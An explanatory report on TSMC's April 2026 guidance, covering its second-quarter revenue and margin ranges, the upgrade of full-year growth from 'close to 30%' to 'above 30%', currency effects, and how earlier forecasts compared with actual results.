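# TSMC's April 2026 guidance: the second-quarter forecast, the raised full-year outlook and how 2026 results compared

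## TSMC and how it publishes forecasts

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker. On 16 April 2026, it forecast second-quarter revenue of $39.0–40.2 billion. For 2026 as a whole, it raised its growth forecast from "close to 30%" to "above 30%" in US dollars and said that capital expenditure, its spending on factories and equipment, would be towards the high end of $52–56 billion. The quarterly range is in the results release from TSMC (2026). The full-year figures come from that day's conference call, and the official transcript is TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

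TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, so many people with no interest in its shares follow its forecasts for an early indication of how much AI hardware is coming. The revenue forecast covers chips that TSMC expects to sell within three months, while capital expenditure affects later supply. C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, told analysts on the April call that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach volume production. Those figures imply that a factory begun in 2026 would reach full output between 2029 and 2031, although new equipment in existing buildings produces chips sooner.

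Revenue is an imperfect measure of how many chips TSMC ships, because prices change too. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's shipments fell slightly while its sales rose 2.0%, because demand for its 3-nanometer process pushed up average prices, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry* (Chang and Huang, 2026).

### What a foundry does, and for whom

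TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. According to its 2025 annual report, the foundry model began with TSMC's founding in 1987, and the company has never designed or sold chips under its own name, so it does not compete with its customers. That arrangement allowed an industry of "fabless" companies to develop, which design and sell chips but own no factories. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

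TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. TrendForce put its share of the global foundry market at 69.9% in 2025, with Samsung second at 7.2%. TSMC claims 40% of a larger market it calls "Foundry 2.0", which also includes packaging, testing, mask-making and companies that make chips of their own design, except memory makers. Both shares use nearly the same figure for TSMC's sales, about $122 billion. TSMC compares this with a market of $305 billion, while TrendForce's percentage implies a market of about $175 billion (calculated from TSMC's sales and share).

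Customers with headquarters in North America brought in 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. TSMC reported that its ten largest customers accounted for 76% of revenue in 2024, up from 68% in 2022. It does not name them in its accounts. Its 2025 annual report lists two customers above 10% of revenue, "Customer A" with 19% and "Customer B" with 17%. The Asia Business Daily, in *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom*, identified Customer A as Nvidia, the main designer of chips for AI data centers, which would make Apple Customer B. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast that Nvidia is now TSMC's largest customer, as PCGamesN reported in *Nvidia beats Apple to become chipmaker TSMC's biggest customer*. Asked about the ranking, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said "We don't discuss that," according to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for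 TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*.

The same table suggests that TSMC's growth now closely follows AI spending. Revenue from Customer A roughly doubled in a year, from NT$352 billion to NT$727 billion, while revenue from Customer B grew by about 3%. Customer A accounted for about 41% of TSMC's revenue growth in 2025 (both percentages are calculations). Most of the AI chips then go to cloud service providers, the companies that run large data centers. TSMC calls them its "customers' customers" and consults them directly about demand when it plans new capacity.

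### Nodes and sales categories

A node is a generation of chipmaking process. TSMC names its nodes after a length in nanometers that shrinks with each generation: N7, N5, N3 and now N2, which entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. After N2, the names switch to ångströms, or tenths of a nanometer, with A16 and A14. Each newer node fits more transistors into the same area or does more computing with the same power. A node can have several versions. N3, for example, includes N3E, N3P and N3X, the last of which TSMC tailored to high-performance computing.

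TSMC keeps making chips on older nodes after a new one arrives, and each quarter it reports how much of its wafer revenue came from each node. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a foundry makes many chips at a time. In the first quarter of 2026, N3 accounted for 25% of wafer revenue, N5 for 36% and N7 for 13%. These add up to 74%, the share TSMC gave for everything at 7 nanometers and below, so N2 was still too small to show in the rounded figures.

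TSMC also divides revenue by the kind of product the chips go into, and calls these categories platforms. The platform descriptions and 2025 revenue shares below come from the annual report, and the 2026 shares come from the April call.

| Category | What it contains | Share of revenue, 2025 | Share, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing (HPC) | AI chips, server and PC processors, chips for tablets, game consoles, networking and base stations | 58% | 61% |
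| Smartphones | Main processors, plus companion chips for radio, power, sensors and displays | 29% | 26% |
| Internet of Things (IoT) | Chips for wearables, smart-home appliances and industrial devices | 5% | 6% |
| Automotive | Chips for driver assistance, entertainment, sensors and power management in cars | 5% | 4% |
| Digital consumer electronics (DCE) | Chips for digital TVs, set-top boxes and cameras | 1% | 1% |
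| Other | | 2% | 2% (calculated as the remainder) |

TSMC's HPC category includes chips for PCs and game consoles as well as AI, though much press coverage treats it as AI alone. Changes in PC or console sales can therefore raise or lower HPC revenue even if data center demand stays the same.

### The reporting calendar

TSMC reports revenue every month, while most large companies report it quarterly. Taiwanese rules require listed companies to post each month's revenue by about the 10th of the following month. The Taipei City Government's *List concerning what information Publicly-held companies should announce to the public* (2013) traces this duty to the Securities and Exchange Act. TSMC published its August 2025 revenue on 10 September (TSMC, 2025) and its April 2026 revenue on 8 May (TSMC, 2026). The monthly report is a few lines long and gives revenue in New Taiwan dollars (NT$), with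 the change from the previous month and from a year earlier. It contains no profit figures or forecasts.

TSMC's monthly revenue figures add up to its quarterly revenue. It reported NT$1,544.83 billion for January to April 2026 and NT$410.73 billion for April alone, and the difference, NT$1,134.10 billion, equals its first-quarter revenue. Investors can therefore calculate a quarter's revenue some days before the quarterly results appear. The June figure was due by about 10 July, while TSMC (2026) had set its second-quarter conference for 16 July, with a quiet period from 6 to 15 July in which it avoids contact with investors. The quarterly results add the profit margins, the breakdown by node and category and, most importantly, the new forecasts.

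TSMC publishes those results quickly. Taipei's listing rules allow 45 days after a quarter ends, and in April 2026 TSMC took 16. It issues a written release, then holds a call on which Wendell Huang reviews the accounts, Wei describes demand and technology, and analysts from banks and research firms ask questions. TSMC (2026) also filed its annual report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on the same day in April, as it must because its shares trade in New York as well as Taipei.

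Guidance, meaning a company's own published forecast of its results, reaches the public in three forms.

TSMC publishes written ranges for three quantities in the next quarter: revenue, gross margin and operating margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, and was 66.2% in the first quarter of 2026. Operating margin, which also subtracts operating expenses such as research and administration, was 58.1%. Analysts usually reduce a range to its midpoint and compute growth from that. The midpoint of the April revenue range, $39.0–40.2 billion, is $39.6 billion (a calculation). TSMC seems to keep the width of its ranges fixed. Its revenue guidance was $31.8–33.0 billion for the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025) and $34.6–35.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Both ranges span $1.2 billion, as the April one does, and the margin ranges span two percentage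 points each time. Because revenue has grown, a $1.2 billion range is now slightly narrower relative to revenue, at about 1.5% either side of the midpoint compared with 1.9% for the third quarter of 2025 (calculations).

For the full year, Wei states a growth rate on the call instead of a range. April's "above 30%" set a minimum but no maximum. When an analyst asked that month how far above 30% growth would be, Wei offered to give a more precise number in July.

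The capital budget is TSMC's planned capital expenditure for the calendar year. TSMC gave a range of $52–56 billion for 2026 in January and can narrow or move it on later calls, as it did in April. It spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter.

Reports on TSMC use two kinds of growth figures. Sequential growth compares a quarter with the previous quarter, and yearly growth compares it with the same quarter a year earlier. TSMC's first-quarter revenue in US dollars rose 6.4% from the previous quarter and 40.6% from a year earlier. The full-year forecast is a yearly figure that compares all of 2026 with all of 2025.

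Investors then compare the guidance with the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts compiled by a data provider such as LSEG, Bloomberg or FactSet. TSMC has no part in setting the consensus. Providers poll different analysts, so news stories about the same results can quote different consensus figures.

### Why there are two currencies

TSMC forecasts revenue in US dollars and reports it in New Taiwan dollars. Wendell Huang explained on a July 2025 call, reproduced in AllMind's *TSM Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), that TSMC keeps its accounts in New Taiwan dollars but earns nearly all its revenue in US dollars. A 1% rise in the New Taiwan dollar therefore lowers reported revenue by 1%, even if TSMC sells the same chips at the same dollar prices. The exchange rate also affects the balance sheet. TSMC (2025) attributed a fall in the amount customers owed it in the second quarter of 2025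 mainly to the stronger New Taiwan dollar. Forecasting in US dollars excludes these currency effects and leaves the part of revenue that TSMC has some control over.

Margins still depend on the exchange rate, because about 75% of the cost of making the chips is in New Taiwan dollars. When that currency strengthens, reported revenue falls while most costs stay the same. TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC expected a 6.6% rise in the New Taiwan dollar to cut its gross margin by about 2.6 percentage points in the third quarter of 2025, which works out to roughly 0.4 points for each 1% rise. This is why each release gives the revenue range first, then an assumed exchange rate that applies only to the margin ranges below it.

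In April 2026 the assumed rate was 31.7 New Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. To compare the revenue forecast with the monthly reports one has to convert it:

- $39.0 billion × 31.7 = about NT$1,236 billion
- $40.2 billion × 31.7 = about NT$1,274 billion

At the exchange rate of 29.0 that TSMC assumed in July 2025, the same forecast would have been NT$1,131–1,166 billion, over 8% lower (also a calculated figure).

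TSMC's revenue growth can differ by several percentage points depending on the currency. TSMC (2026) reported that revenue grew 35.9% in 2025 in US dollars but 31.6% in New Taiwan dollars. The monthly report of May 2026 showed growth of 29.9% for January to April in New Taiwan dollars, while the forecast of "above 30%" is in US dollars. Comparing the two directly could wrongly suggest that TSMC was running just short of its forecast. In the first quarter, for which both figures exist, revenue grew 35.1% in New Taiwan dollars and 40.6% in US dollars.

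### A forecast, not a promise

Guidance is legally a "forward-looking statement", and a US statute of 1995 gives companies some protection when such statements turn out wrong. Under that statute, TSMC (2026) attaches a notice to its full earnings release warning that actual results may differ materially. The possible reasons it lists include swings in the chip market, strong competition, natural disasters, exchange rates and a cut in orders from one or more large customers. The last risk matters because two customers provide 36% of TSMC's revenue. TSMC also disclaims any duty to update a forecast between announcements, except where the law requires it, so its silence in May or June does not confirm the April forecast.

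TSMC's recent results have been at or above the top of its guidance. First-quarter revenue of $35.90 billion was just above the guided range, and gross margin was 1.2 percentage points above its range. Second-quarter revenue was $40.2 billion, the top of the April range, according to Statementdog's transcript of the July call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

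## The second-quarter forecast: revenue, margins and tax

TSMC made its April forecast after a first quarter that beat its guidance. Revenue was $35.90 billion, just above the forecast range of $34.6–35.8 billion. Margins beat the forecast more clearly, with a gross margin of 66.2% against a forecast of 63–65% and an operating margin of 58.1% against 54–56%. Currency explains almost none of the difference, because the exchange rate averaged 31.59 New Taiwan dollars to the US dollar and TSMC had assumed 31.6. Wendell Huang told analysts that the factories had run fuller and cost savings had been larger than expected. Net profit was NT$572.48 billion, about half of revenue.

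HPC revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter and reached 61% of total revenue, while smartphone revenue fell 11%. HPC added roughly NT$116 billion, more than the company's total increase of about NT$88 billion (calculated from rounded shares).

### The April forecast, line by line

| | First quarter of 2026, actual | Second quarter, forecast | Midpoint (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $35.90 billion | $39.0–40.2 billion | $39.6 billion |
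| Gross margin | 66.2% | 65.5–67.5% | 66.5% |
| Operating margin | 58.1% | 56.5–58.5% | 57.5% |
| New Taiwan dollars per US dollar | 31.59 | 31.7 (assumed) | |

The growth rates follow from the midpoint of the revenue range:

- Midpoint: (39.0 + 40.2) ÷ 2 = $39.6 billion
- Sequential growth: 39.6 ÷ 35.90 − 1 = 10.3%
- Yearly growth: 39.6 ÷ 30.1 − 1 = 31.6%

On the call, TSMC rounded the growth figures to 10% sequentially and 32% year over year. By calculation, revenue at the low end of the range would be up 8.6% from the first quarter and 29.6% from a year earlier, and revenue at the high end would be up 12.0% and 33.6%.

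The forecast implied yearly growth of 32%, down from 40.6% in the first quarter, mostly because the comparison quarter a year earlier was stronger. Revenue in the second quarter of 2025 had jumped 17.8% from the previous quarter, to $30.1 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). Growth from the previous quarter, which that jump does not affect, was forecast to rise from 6.4% to about 10%.

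Some press reports got the range wrong. Chen (2026), in *TSMC guides over 15% 2Q26 revenue growth*, put the upper end at $42 billion and the maximum sequential growth at 17%. The upper end in TSMC's release is $40.2 billion, which implies growth of at most 12%.

At the midpoints of TSMC's forecast, gross margin would rise by 0.3 percentage points and operating margin would fall by 0.6. Operating expenses, the gap between the two, would rise from 8.1% of revenue to 9.0%, or from about $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion (calculated). An increase of more than a fifth in one quarter would be large, and TSMC was probably just being cautious. In each of the three previous quarters, it had forecast a gap of 9 to 10 points and then reported one of 8.1 to 8.9 (also calculated). The lower operating margin forecast was therefore weak evidence that TSMC expected to become less profitable. Even at the midpoints,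 operating profit would rise about 9%, from $20.9 billion to $22.8 billion.

Huang said on the call that the second-quarter tax rate, which was not in the written forecast, would be about 20%. He attributed the rate to a tax that TSMC would have to record on undistributed retained earnings, the profits that a company keeps instead of paying out as dividends. TSMC keeps most of its profits. In 2025 it earned NT$66.25 per share and paid shareholders NT$18, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

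Huang still expected a tax rate of 17–18% for the full year, which would mean roughly 16–17% in the other three quarters if profits were equal in all four. A 20% rate reduces net profit by about 3% compared with a 17.5% rate. The 16–17% and 3% figures are calculations. The tax rate does not affect gross or operating margin, which TSMC calculates before tax.

### Why TSMC can forecast a quarter so closely

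A range of 1.5% either side of the midpoint is narrow for a company whose sales had grown by 41% in a year. One reason is that an advanced wafer typically spends months in the factory. TSMC issued its forecast 16 days into a 91-day quarter, so much of what it would sell by the end of June must already have been in production.

TSMC's inventory gives a rough idea of how much. At the end of March, the company held 80 days of inventory, meaning its stock was worth the same as 80 days of manufacturing costs. The figure includes raw materials and finished goods as well as wafers in progress, so it does not measure production time. It had risen by six days, which Huang linked to the start-up of N2 and strong demand for N3.

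Customers also design each chip for a particular process, and TSMC begins working with them at least two to three years in advance, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025). C.C. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that this gives the company "a very good idea" of customers' product and production plans over several years. Neither remark describes binding orders, but a company with this much notice is unlikely to misjudge the next three months by much.

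In April 2026 the most important reason was probably that TSMC could not make enough chips to meet demand. Wei called supply "very tight" and expected it to stay that way into 2027. A foundry with idle factories has to estimate how much its customers will order, but when demand exceeds its capacity, its revenue depends mainly on its own output and prices. Wei said that TSMC does not change prices dramatically. If one customer cuts an order, another will probably take the capacity, but it can't use the half-finished wafers because they carry the first customer's design.

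Full factories also limit how far revenue can exceed the forecast. TSMC can get more wafers out of existing equipment, convert N5 tools to make N3 chips, and shift work between N7, N5 and N3. These measures add some output within a quarter, but a new factory takes years. This would explain why TSMC tends to beat its revenue guidance by only a little.

The crisis in the Middle East had raised doubts about supplies of helium, hydrogen and the liquefied natural gas that Taiwan uses for power, and a shortage could cause TSMC to miss its forecast. Huang said that TSMC had several suppliers and a safety stock of specialty gases, and that he expected no near-term disruption. He added that Taiwan's government had secured enough natural gas "through at least May", which left June, the last month of the quarter, dependent on further purchases.

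### What moves the gross margin

TSMC says that six factors determine its profitability. On the July 2025 call TSMC listed them as:

- the development and ramp-up of leading technology
- pricing
- capacity utilization, the share of its capacity in use
- cost reduction
- technology mix, the balance between nodes with different margins
- the exchange rate

TSMC listed the same six factors in April 2022. It describes the exchange rate as the only one outside its control, although utilization also depends heavily on demand.

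Huang expected higher utilization and lower costs to raise the gross margin in the second quarter of 2026, with overseas factories offsetting part of the gain. The other factors he mentioned in April mostly applied to the second half of the year.

A large part of TSMC's operating costs is fixed, according to its 2020 annual report. Higher factory utilization therefore lowers the average cost per wafer. If two-thirds of manufacturing costs were fixed, a share chosen only for illustration, selling 3% more wafers at the same prices would raise the gross margin by about 0.7 percentage points from the first quarter's 66.2%.

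The same effect works in reverse when demand falls. During the 2023 industry downturn, gross margin dropped 2.2 points in one quarter, to 54.1%. TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) attributed the drop mainly to lower utilization and more expensive electricity.

**Cost improvement** is TSMC's term for savings that include what it calls productivity gains, or getting more wafers from its factories. These gains lower the cost of each wafer, and during a shortage TSMC can also sell the additional wafers. Huang does not say how many margin points the gains contribute, so outsiders cannot separate their effect from that of utilization.

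TSMC's factories in Arizona and Japan have higher costs than those in Taiwan. Huang expected them to lower the company's gross margin by 2–3 percentage points in the early years of the expansion and by 3–4 points later. Each figure is measured against what the margin would have been without those factories, so reductions of 2–3 points in two consecutive years do not add up to 4–6. On quarterly revenue of $39.6 billion, a reduction of 2–3 points works out to about $0.8–1.2 billion of gross profit.

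TSMC has overestimated this effect before. It forecast dilution of 2–3 points for 2025, then cut the estimate to 1–2 points that October, crediting its larger overall scale.

A new node such as N2 usually earns less at first, because TSMC must start writing off expensive equipment while output is still small. In January Huang said that N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity. He expected depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and equipment, to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, mainly because of N2.

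In April he repeated his January forecast that N2 would start to dilute the margin in the second half and lower the full-year figure by 2–3 points. If all of that dilution falls in the second half, it would be nearly twice as large there, or up to 4–6 points assuming equal revenue in both halves. In July TSMC put the second-half dilution lower, at 3–4 points. Gross margin fell in the third quarter as N2 shipments rose, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

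Huang expected the gross margin on N3 to reach and pass the company average in the second half of 2026. In January he had said only "sometime in 2026". N3 began volume production in late 2022, so reaching the average would have taken almost four years. That slightly understates N3's progress, because the average itself rose from 59.1% in the second quarter of 2022, according to TSMC's *Q2 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), to 66.2% at the start of 2026.

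N3 brought in 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter, so by a rough calculation, a four-point improvement in its margin would add about one point to the company's overall margin. Huang said that margins on older nodes have generally become very high once TSMC has fully depreciated the equipment. Haas Liu, a Bank of America analyst on the call, noted that some N3 equipment would be fully depreciated by 2027.

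Huang warned that the Middle East crisis was likely to raise the prices of certain chemicals and gases and might affect profitability, but he said it was too early to estimate the effect. In July 2022, rising costs, including raw materials and electricity, had also led TSMC to forecast a decline of 0.6 percentage points in gross margin, despite a slightly better exchange rate.

Each 1% change in the exchange rate between the New Taiwan dollar and the US dollar moves TSMC's gross margin by about 0.4 points. Moving the margin from the middle of the April range to either end would therefore take a change of about 2.5%, to roughly 30.9 or 32.5 New Taiwan dollars to the US dollar (calculated). Changes of that size do happen within a quarter. TSMC assumed a rate of 32.5 for the second quarter of 2025, but the actual average was 31.05.

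Even with these pressures, the April forecast for gross margin was far above TSMC's long-term target of "56% and higher through the cycle", which the company had raised in January from 53% and left unchanged in April. Asked whether the shortage of AI chips had changed TSMC's thinking, Huang said that long-term planning was continuous and that the company would announce any change. A target that has to hold through downturns will be below the margin in a boom, but a gap of more than ten points also suggests that TSMC did not want investors to treat 66% as normal.

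### How earlier forecasts compared with results

In each of the three quarters before the April forecast, revenue was just above the top of the guided range. Three earlier quarters show a similar pattern. The guidance and results in the table come from TSMC's calls, releases and investor pages, including TSMC (2025) for the third quarter of 2025, TSMC (2024) for the first quarter of 2024 and TSMC's guidance page for the third quarter of 2020. The last two columns are calculations.

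| Quarter | Guided revenue ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) | Compared with the top of the range | Compared with the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2020 | 11.2–11.5 | 12.14 | +5.6% | +7.0% |
| Second, 2022 | 17.6–18.2 | 18.2 | 0% | +1.7% |
| First, 2024 | 18.0–18.8 | 18.87 | +0.4% | +2.6% |
| Third, 2025 | 31.8–33.0 | 33.10 | +0.3% | +2.2% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 32.2–33.4 | 33.7 | +0.9% | +2.7% |
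| First, 2026 | 34.6–35.8 | 35.90 | +0.3% | +2.0% |

Revenue in the second quarter of 2025 also exceeded guidance, which makes four quarters in a row. The guidance range was only $0.3 billion wide in 2020, when TSMC was much smaller.

Growth rates computed from the midpoint have therefore been too low. In one quarter, the fourth of 2025, the midpoint implied a 1% fall from the previous quarter, but revenue rose 1.9%. The top of the range was the better estimate over these quarters.

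TSMC was even more cautious in its margin forecasts. The next table separates the effect of currency, using the rule that each 1% change in the exchange rate moves margins by 0.4 percentage points.

| Quarter | Gross margin, guided | Gross margin, actual | Points above midpoint | Of which currency (estimate) | Operating margin, guided | Operating margin, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 55.5–57.5% | 59.5% | 3.0 | 1.3 | 45.5–47.5% | 50.6% |
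| Fourth, 2025 | 59–61% | 62.3% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 49–51% | 54.0% |
| First, 2026 | 63–65% | 66.2% | 2.2 | 0.0 | 54–56% | 58.1% |

Huang said the exchange rate was the main reason gross margin exceeded its range in the third quarter of 2025. But currency accounts for less than half of the gap between the result and the midpoint. Without the currency effect, gross margin beat the midpoint by a similar amount in all three quarters (1.7, 1.8 and 2.2 points). TSMC seems to have consistently underestimated its cost savings and utilization, or to have left room for both to fall short. Operating margin finished even further above its range, by 2.1 to 3.1 points.

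The margin pattern is less reliable over a longer period. In the first quarter of 2024, gross margin was 53.1%, near the middle of its 52–54% forecast range, even though revenue was above its range.

Second-quarter revenue was $40.2 billion, at the top of the range forecast in April. If it had again beaten the midpoint by 2.0–2.7%, it would have been slightly higher, at about $40.4–40.7 billion by calculation. Gross margin was 67.7%, which was 1.2 points above the midpoint of its forecast, a smaller gap than in any of the three previous quarters.

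The revenue table covers only quarters in which TSMC was growing, and none from the 2023 downturn. Revenue may tend to finish near the top of the forecast range because customers want more chips than TSMC can make. If so, the pattern would be least reliable when demand fell.

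## The full-year forecast: from "close to 30%" to "above 30%"

TSMC's full-year forecasts are much less precise than its quarterly ones. Its April forecast of revenue growth "above 30%" for 2026 mattered mainly for what it implied about the second half, for which TSMC had published no other forecast.

### The starting point in January

On 15 January 2026, C.C. Wei told analysts that TSMC expected 2026 revenue to rise "by close to 30%" in US dollars. Revenue had grown 35.9% in 2025, to $122.4 billion, so he was forecasting slower growth. But growth of 30% would add $36.7 billion, more than the $32.3 billion added in 2025 (both calculated).

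Wei compared this with a forecast of 14% growth for the wider industry that TSMC calls Foundry 2.0, which had grown 16% in 2025. Growth of 14% would add about $43 billion to this $305 billion market. TSMC makes up 40% of the market, and under the January forecast it would account for about $37 billion of the increase. The other companies together would grow by only about 3% (calculated).

### What "above 30%" required of the second half

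In April, Wei said TSMC had "strong confidence" that revenue would "now grow by above 30%". Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, took this to mean "a bit higher than 30%" and asked how much more was possible, given the tight supply. Wei put off giving a more precise number until July, when the forecast became "slightly above 40%". TSMC raised it to 44% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

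Lin did not have to wait until July for a minimum. TSMC had already reported the first quarter and given a range for the second, so the least that the second half could bring in follows by subtraction (all calculated):

- Revenue at exactly 30% growth: 122.4 × 1.30 = $159.1 billion
- First quarter plus second-quarter midpoint: 35.9 + 39.6 = $75.5 billion
- Left for the second half: 159.1 − 75.5 = $83.6 billion, or $41.8 billion a quarter

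TSMC's revenue in the second half of 2025 was $66.8 billion, so $83.6 billion would be 25% more. Year-over-year growth in the first half of 2026 was about 36%. Much of the apparent slowdown comes from the higher base in the second half of 2025, when revenue was 20% larger than in the first half. Yearly growth could therefore fall sharply while revenue kept rising from quarter to quarter.

Sequential growth shows more clearly what TSMC was committing itself to. All results in the table are calculated, assuming second-quarter revenue at the midpoint of the forecast range and then the same sequential growth in the third and fourth quarters.

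| Sequential growth in each of the last two quarters | Fourth-quarter revenue | Growth for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $39.6 billion | 26% |
| 3.7% | $42.6 billion | 30% |
| 6.4% (the first quarter's rate) | $44.8 billion | 33% |
| 10.3% (the rate forecast for the second quarter) | $48.2 billion | 37% |

If revenue had stayed flat after June, full-year growth would have been about 26%, so the April forecast of above 30% depended on further growth. Less than 4% a quarter would have been enough, and TSMC had just grown 6.4% in one quarter and was forecasting about 10% for the next.

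TSMC may not have become more optimistic about the second half between January and April. Suppose that in January it expected first-quarter revenue of $35.2 billion, the midpoint of its guidance, followed by steady quarterly growth that would bring full-year growth to 30%. Revenue would then grow about 8% a quarter, reaching $73.3 billion in the first half and about $86 billion in the second. By April, TSMC was on course for $75.5 billion in the first half. The extra $2.2 billion would add 1.8 percentage points to full-year growth, enough to turn "close to 30%" into "above 30%" with no change to the second half. TSMC never published a quarterly breakdown of its January forecast, so the steady path is only an illustration, but it suggests that the stronger first half could account for most of the April upgrade.

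### A floor and a point forecast

"Close to 30%" is a vague point forecast. It is the growth that TSMC thought most likely, and it implies revenue of $159 billion or slightly less. The final result can be higher or lower than that.

"Above 30%" is a minimum, so readers can use it to work out the least TSMC expected to sell, as in the subtraction above, but not the amount it thought most likely. Growth of 31% and growth of 44% would both satisfy the forecast, although they differ by about $16 billion of revenue (calculated). Anyone who put 30% into a spreadsheet as TSMC's estimate for the year was treating a minimum as a best guess. It would also be a mistake to infer from "above" alone that the company expected much higher growth. Evidence for that had to come from other sources, such as the shortage of capacity or TSMC's past forecasts.

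The switch from one kind of forecast to the other also makes the size of the upgrade impossible to measure. The increase would be about $2.4 billion, or 6% of one quarter's revenue (calculated), if TSMC meant 29% in January and 31% in April, but $11 billion if it privately expected 38% by April.

Even TSMC's point forecasts leave a lot of room for interpretation. In January 2024, Wei forecast that revenue would grow by a "low-to-mid 20 percent" that year. Wang (2024) treated 25% as the upper limit in *TSMC expects up to 25% revenue growth*. TrendForce converted the same words into a range of 21–26%, while Lincoln Daily News ran the headline *TSMC bullish on AI demand, forecasts 20% revenue growth this year* (2024). The difference between 20% and 26% growth was about $4 billion on 2023 revenue of roughly $69 billion (both calculated).

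### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

TSMC's forecasts for the two previous years both started well below the final result.

| Year | January | April | July | Final growth in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Low to mid-20s percent | Unchanged | Slightly above mid-20s percent | 30% |
| 2025 | Close to mid-20s percent | Unchanged | Around 30% | 35.9% |

The 2024 forecast followed a year in which TSMC's revenue fell 4.5% in New Taiwan dollars, according to Wang. Alpha Spread's *TSMC's Growth Amidst Industry Downturn* puts the fall at 8.7%, which appears to be the figure in US dollars. In April 2024, TSMC cut its forecast for foundry industry growth from the roughly 20% it had expected in January to "mid- to high-teens percent", citing weak consumer sentiment and geopolitical uncertainty, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). It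 did not change the forecast for its own growth, even though an earthquake two weeks earlier had forced it to scrap some of the wafers in production.

The first upgrade came in July 2024 (Abdulkadir, 2024, *Earnings call*). Revenue for 2024 grew by roughly 30% to about $90 billion (both figures calculated), or by 33.9% in New Taiwan dollars (TSMC, 2025).

In January 2025, TSMC forecast growth "close to mid-20%" for the year, according to Quartr's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSM) Q4 2024 earnings summary*. After another earthquake within weeks, TSMC (2025) estimated its losses at NT$5.3 billion and announced that the full-year outlook had not changed. Bloomberg's *TSMC Raises Outlook in Vote of Confidence for AI ‘Megatrend’* (2025) implies that TSMC also left the forecast unchanged in April, since it counted October's upgrade as the second of the year and dated the first to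 July.

Anyone could have worked out the October upgrade, to "close to mid-30s percent", from TSMC's quarterly figures. The company had reported three quarters by then and had just given a range for the fourth. Adding the midpoint of that range to the first three quarters gives annual revenue of $121.6 billion, or growth of 35% (calculated). Growth finished about one point higher because fourth-quarter revenue was $0.9 billion above the midpoint.

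TSMC's January forecasts were too low in both 2024 and 2025, and it first raised them in July of each year. Growth finished about 5–9 points above the January forecast in 2024, depending on how "low to mid-20s" is read, and about 11 points above it in 2025 (calculated). Adding the same margins to "close to 30%" would have given a 2026 forecast of roughly 35–41%, which is closer to the actual result than April's "above 30%" but still too low.

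The April 2026 increase was unusually early, since TSMC had not raised its full-year forecast by April in either of the two previous years. But two years are a short record, and these two are hardly independent because the same boom in AI chips lifted revenue in both. They also give no indication of how TSMC's forecasts change when demand is falling.

### Caution or real uncertainty

One explanation for this record is that TSMC deliberately forecasts less than it expects. Another is that its estimates are honest and demand has repeatedly exceeded them.

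The best evidence that TSMC's forecasts are deliberately cautious comes from July 2025, when it raised its full-year growth forecast to "around 30%". On 2024 revenue of $90.1 billion, that implied about $117.1 billion for 2025. Revenue for the first two quarters plus the midpoint of the third-quarter forecast came to $88.1 billion. That left $29.0 billion for the fourth quarter, about 10% less than the third-quarter midpoint (all calculated).

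Gokul Hariharan, an analyst at JPMorgan, noticed this on the call and asked whether customers had told TSMC to expect a decline or the company was just "being cautious and conservative". Wei answered that TSMC had taken possible tariffs and other uncertainties into account and had become "more conservative". He added that he expected to reach the company's "high-end target".

Fourth-quarter revenue was $33.7 billion, 16% more than the July forecast implied. That accounts for about 5.2 of the 5.9 points by which 2025 growth exceeded the forecast (calculated). When TSMC forecasts a quarter directly, revenue usually comes within 3% of the midpoint, and the fourth quarter was only eleven weeks away. On the same call, Wei described capacity at 7 nanometers and below as "very tight". It therefore seems unlikely that TSMC considered a 10% fall the most likely outcome.

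There is also evidence that demand surprised TSMC. On TSMC's October 2025 call, Wei said AI demand was stronger "than we thought three months ago". An executive explaining an upgrade might say that anyway, so the remark is weak evidence on its own. TSMC's spending is somewhat better evidence. In July 2025 the company raised its revenue forecast but kept its capital budget at $38–42 billion, and Wendell Huang cited macroeconomic uncertainty as one consideration. A company sure of much higher demand would have had a reason to spend more. This is still weak evidence, because capital spending mostly serves later years and TSMC cannot always get more equipment at short notice.

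Early forecasts are also unreliable because much of the year's revenue is still unknown. In April 2026, first-quarter revenue and the midpoint of the second-quarter forecast made up 47% of the revenue needed for 30% growth in 2026. If second-half revenue were 10% above the amount needed, full-year growth would be almost seven points higher. In July 2025, the equivalent share for that year was 75% (all figures calculated). An honest estimate made in January or April can miss by a wide margin, but one made in July is less likely to.

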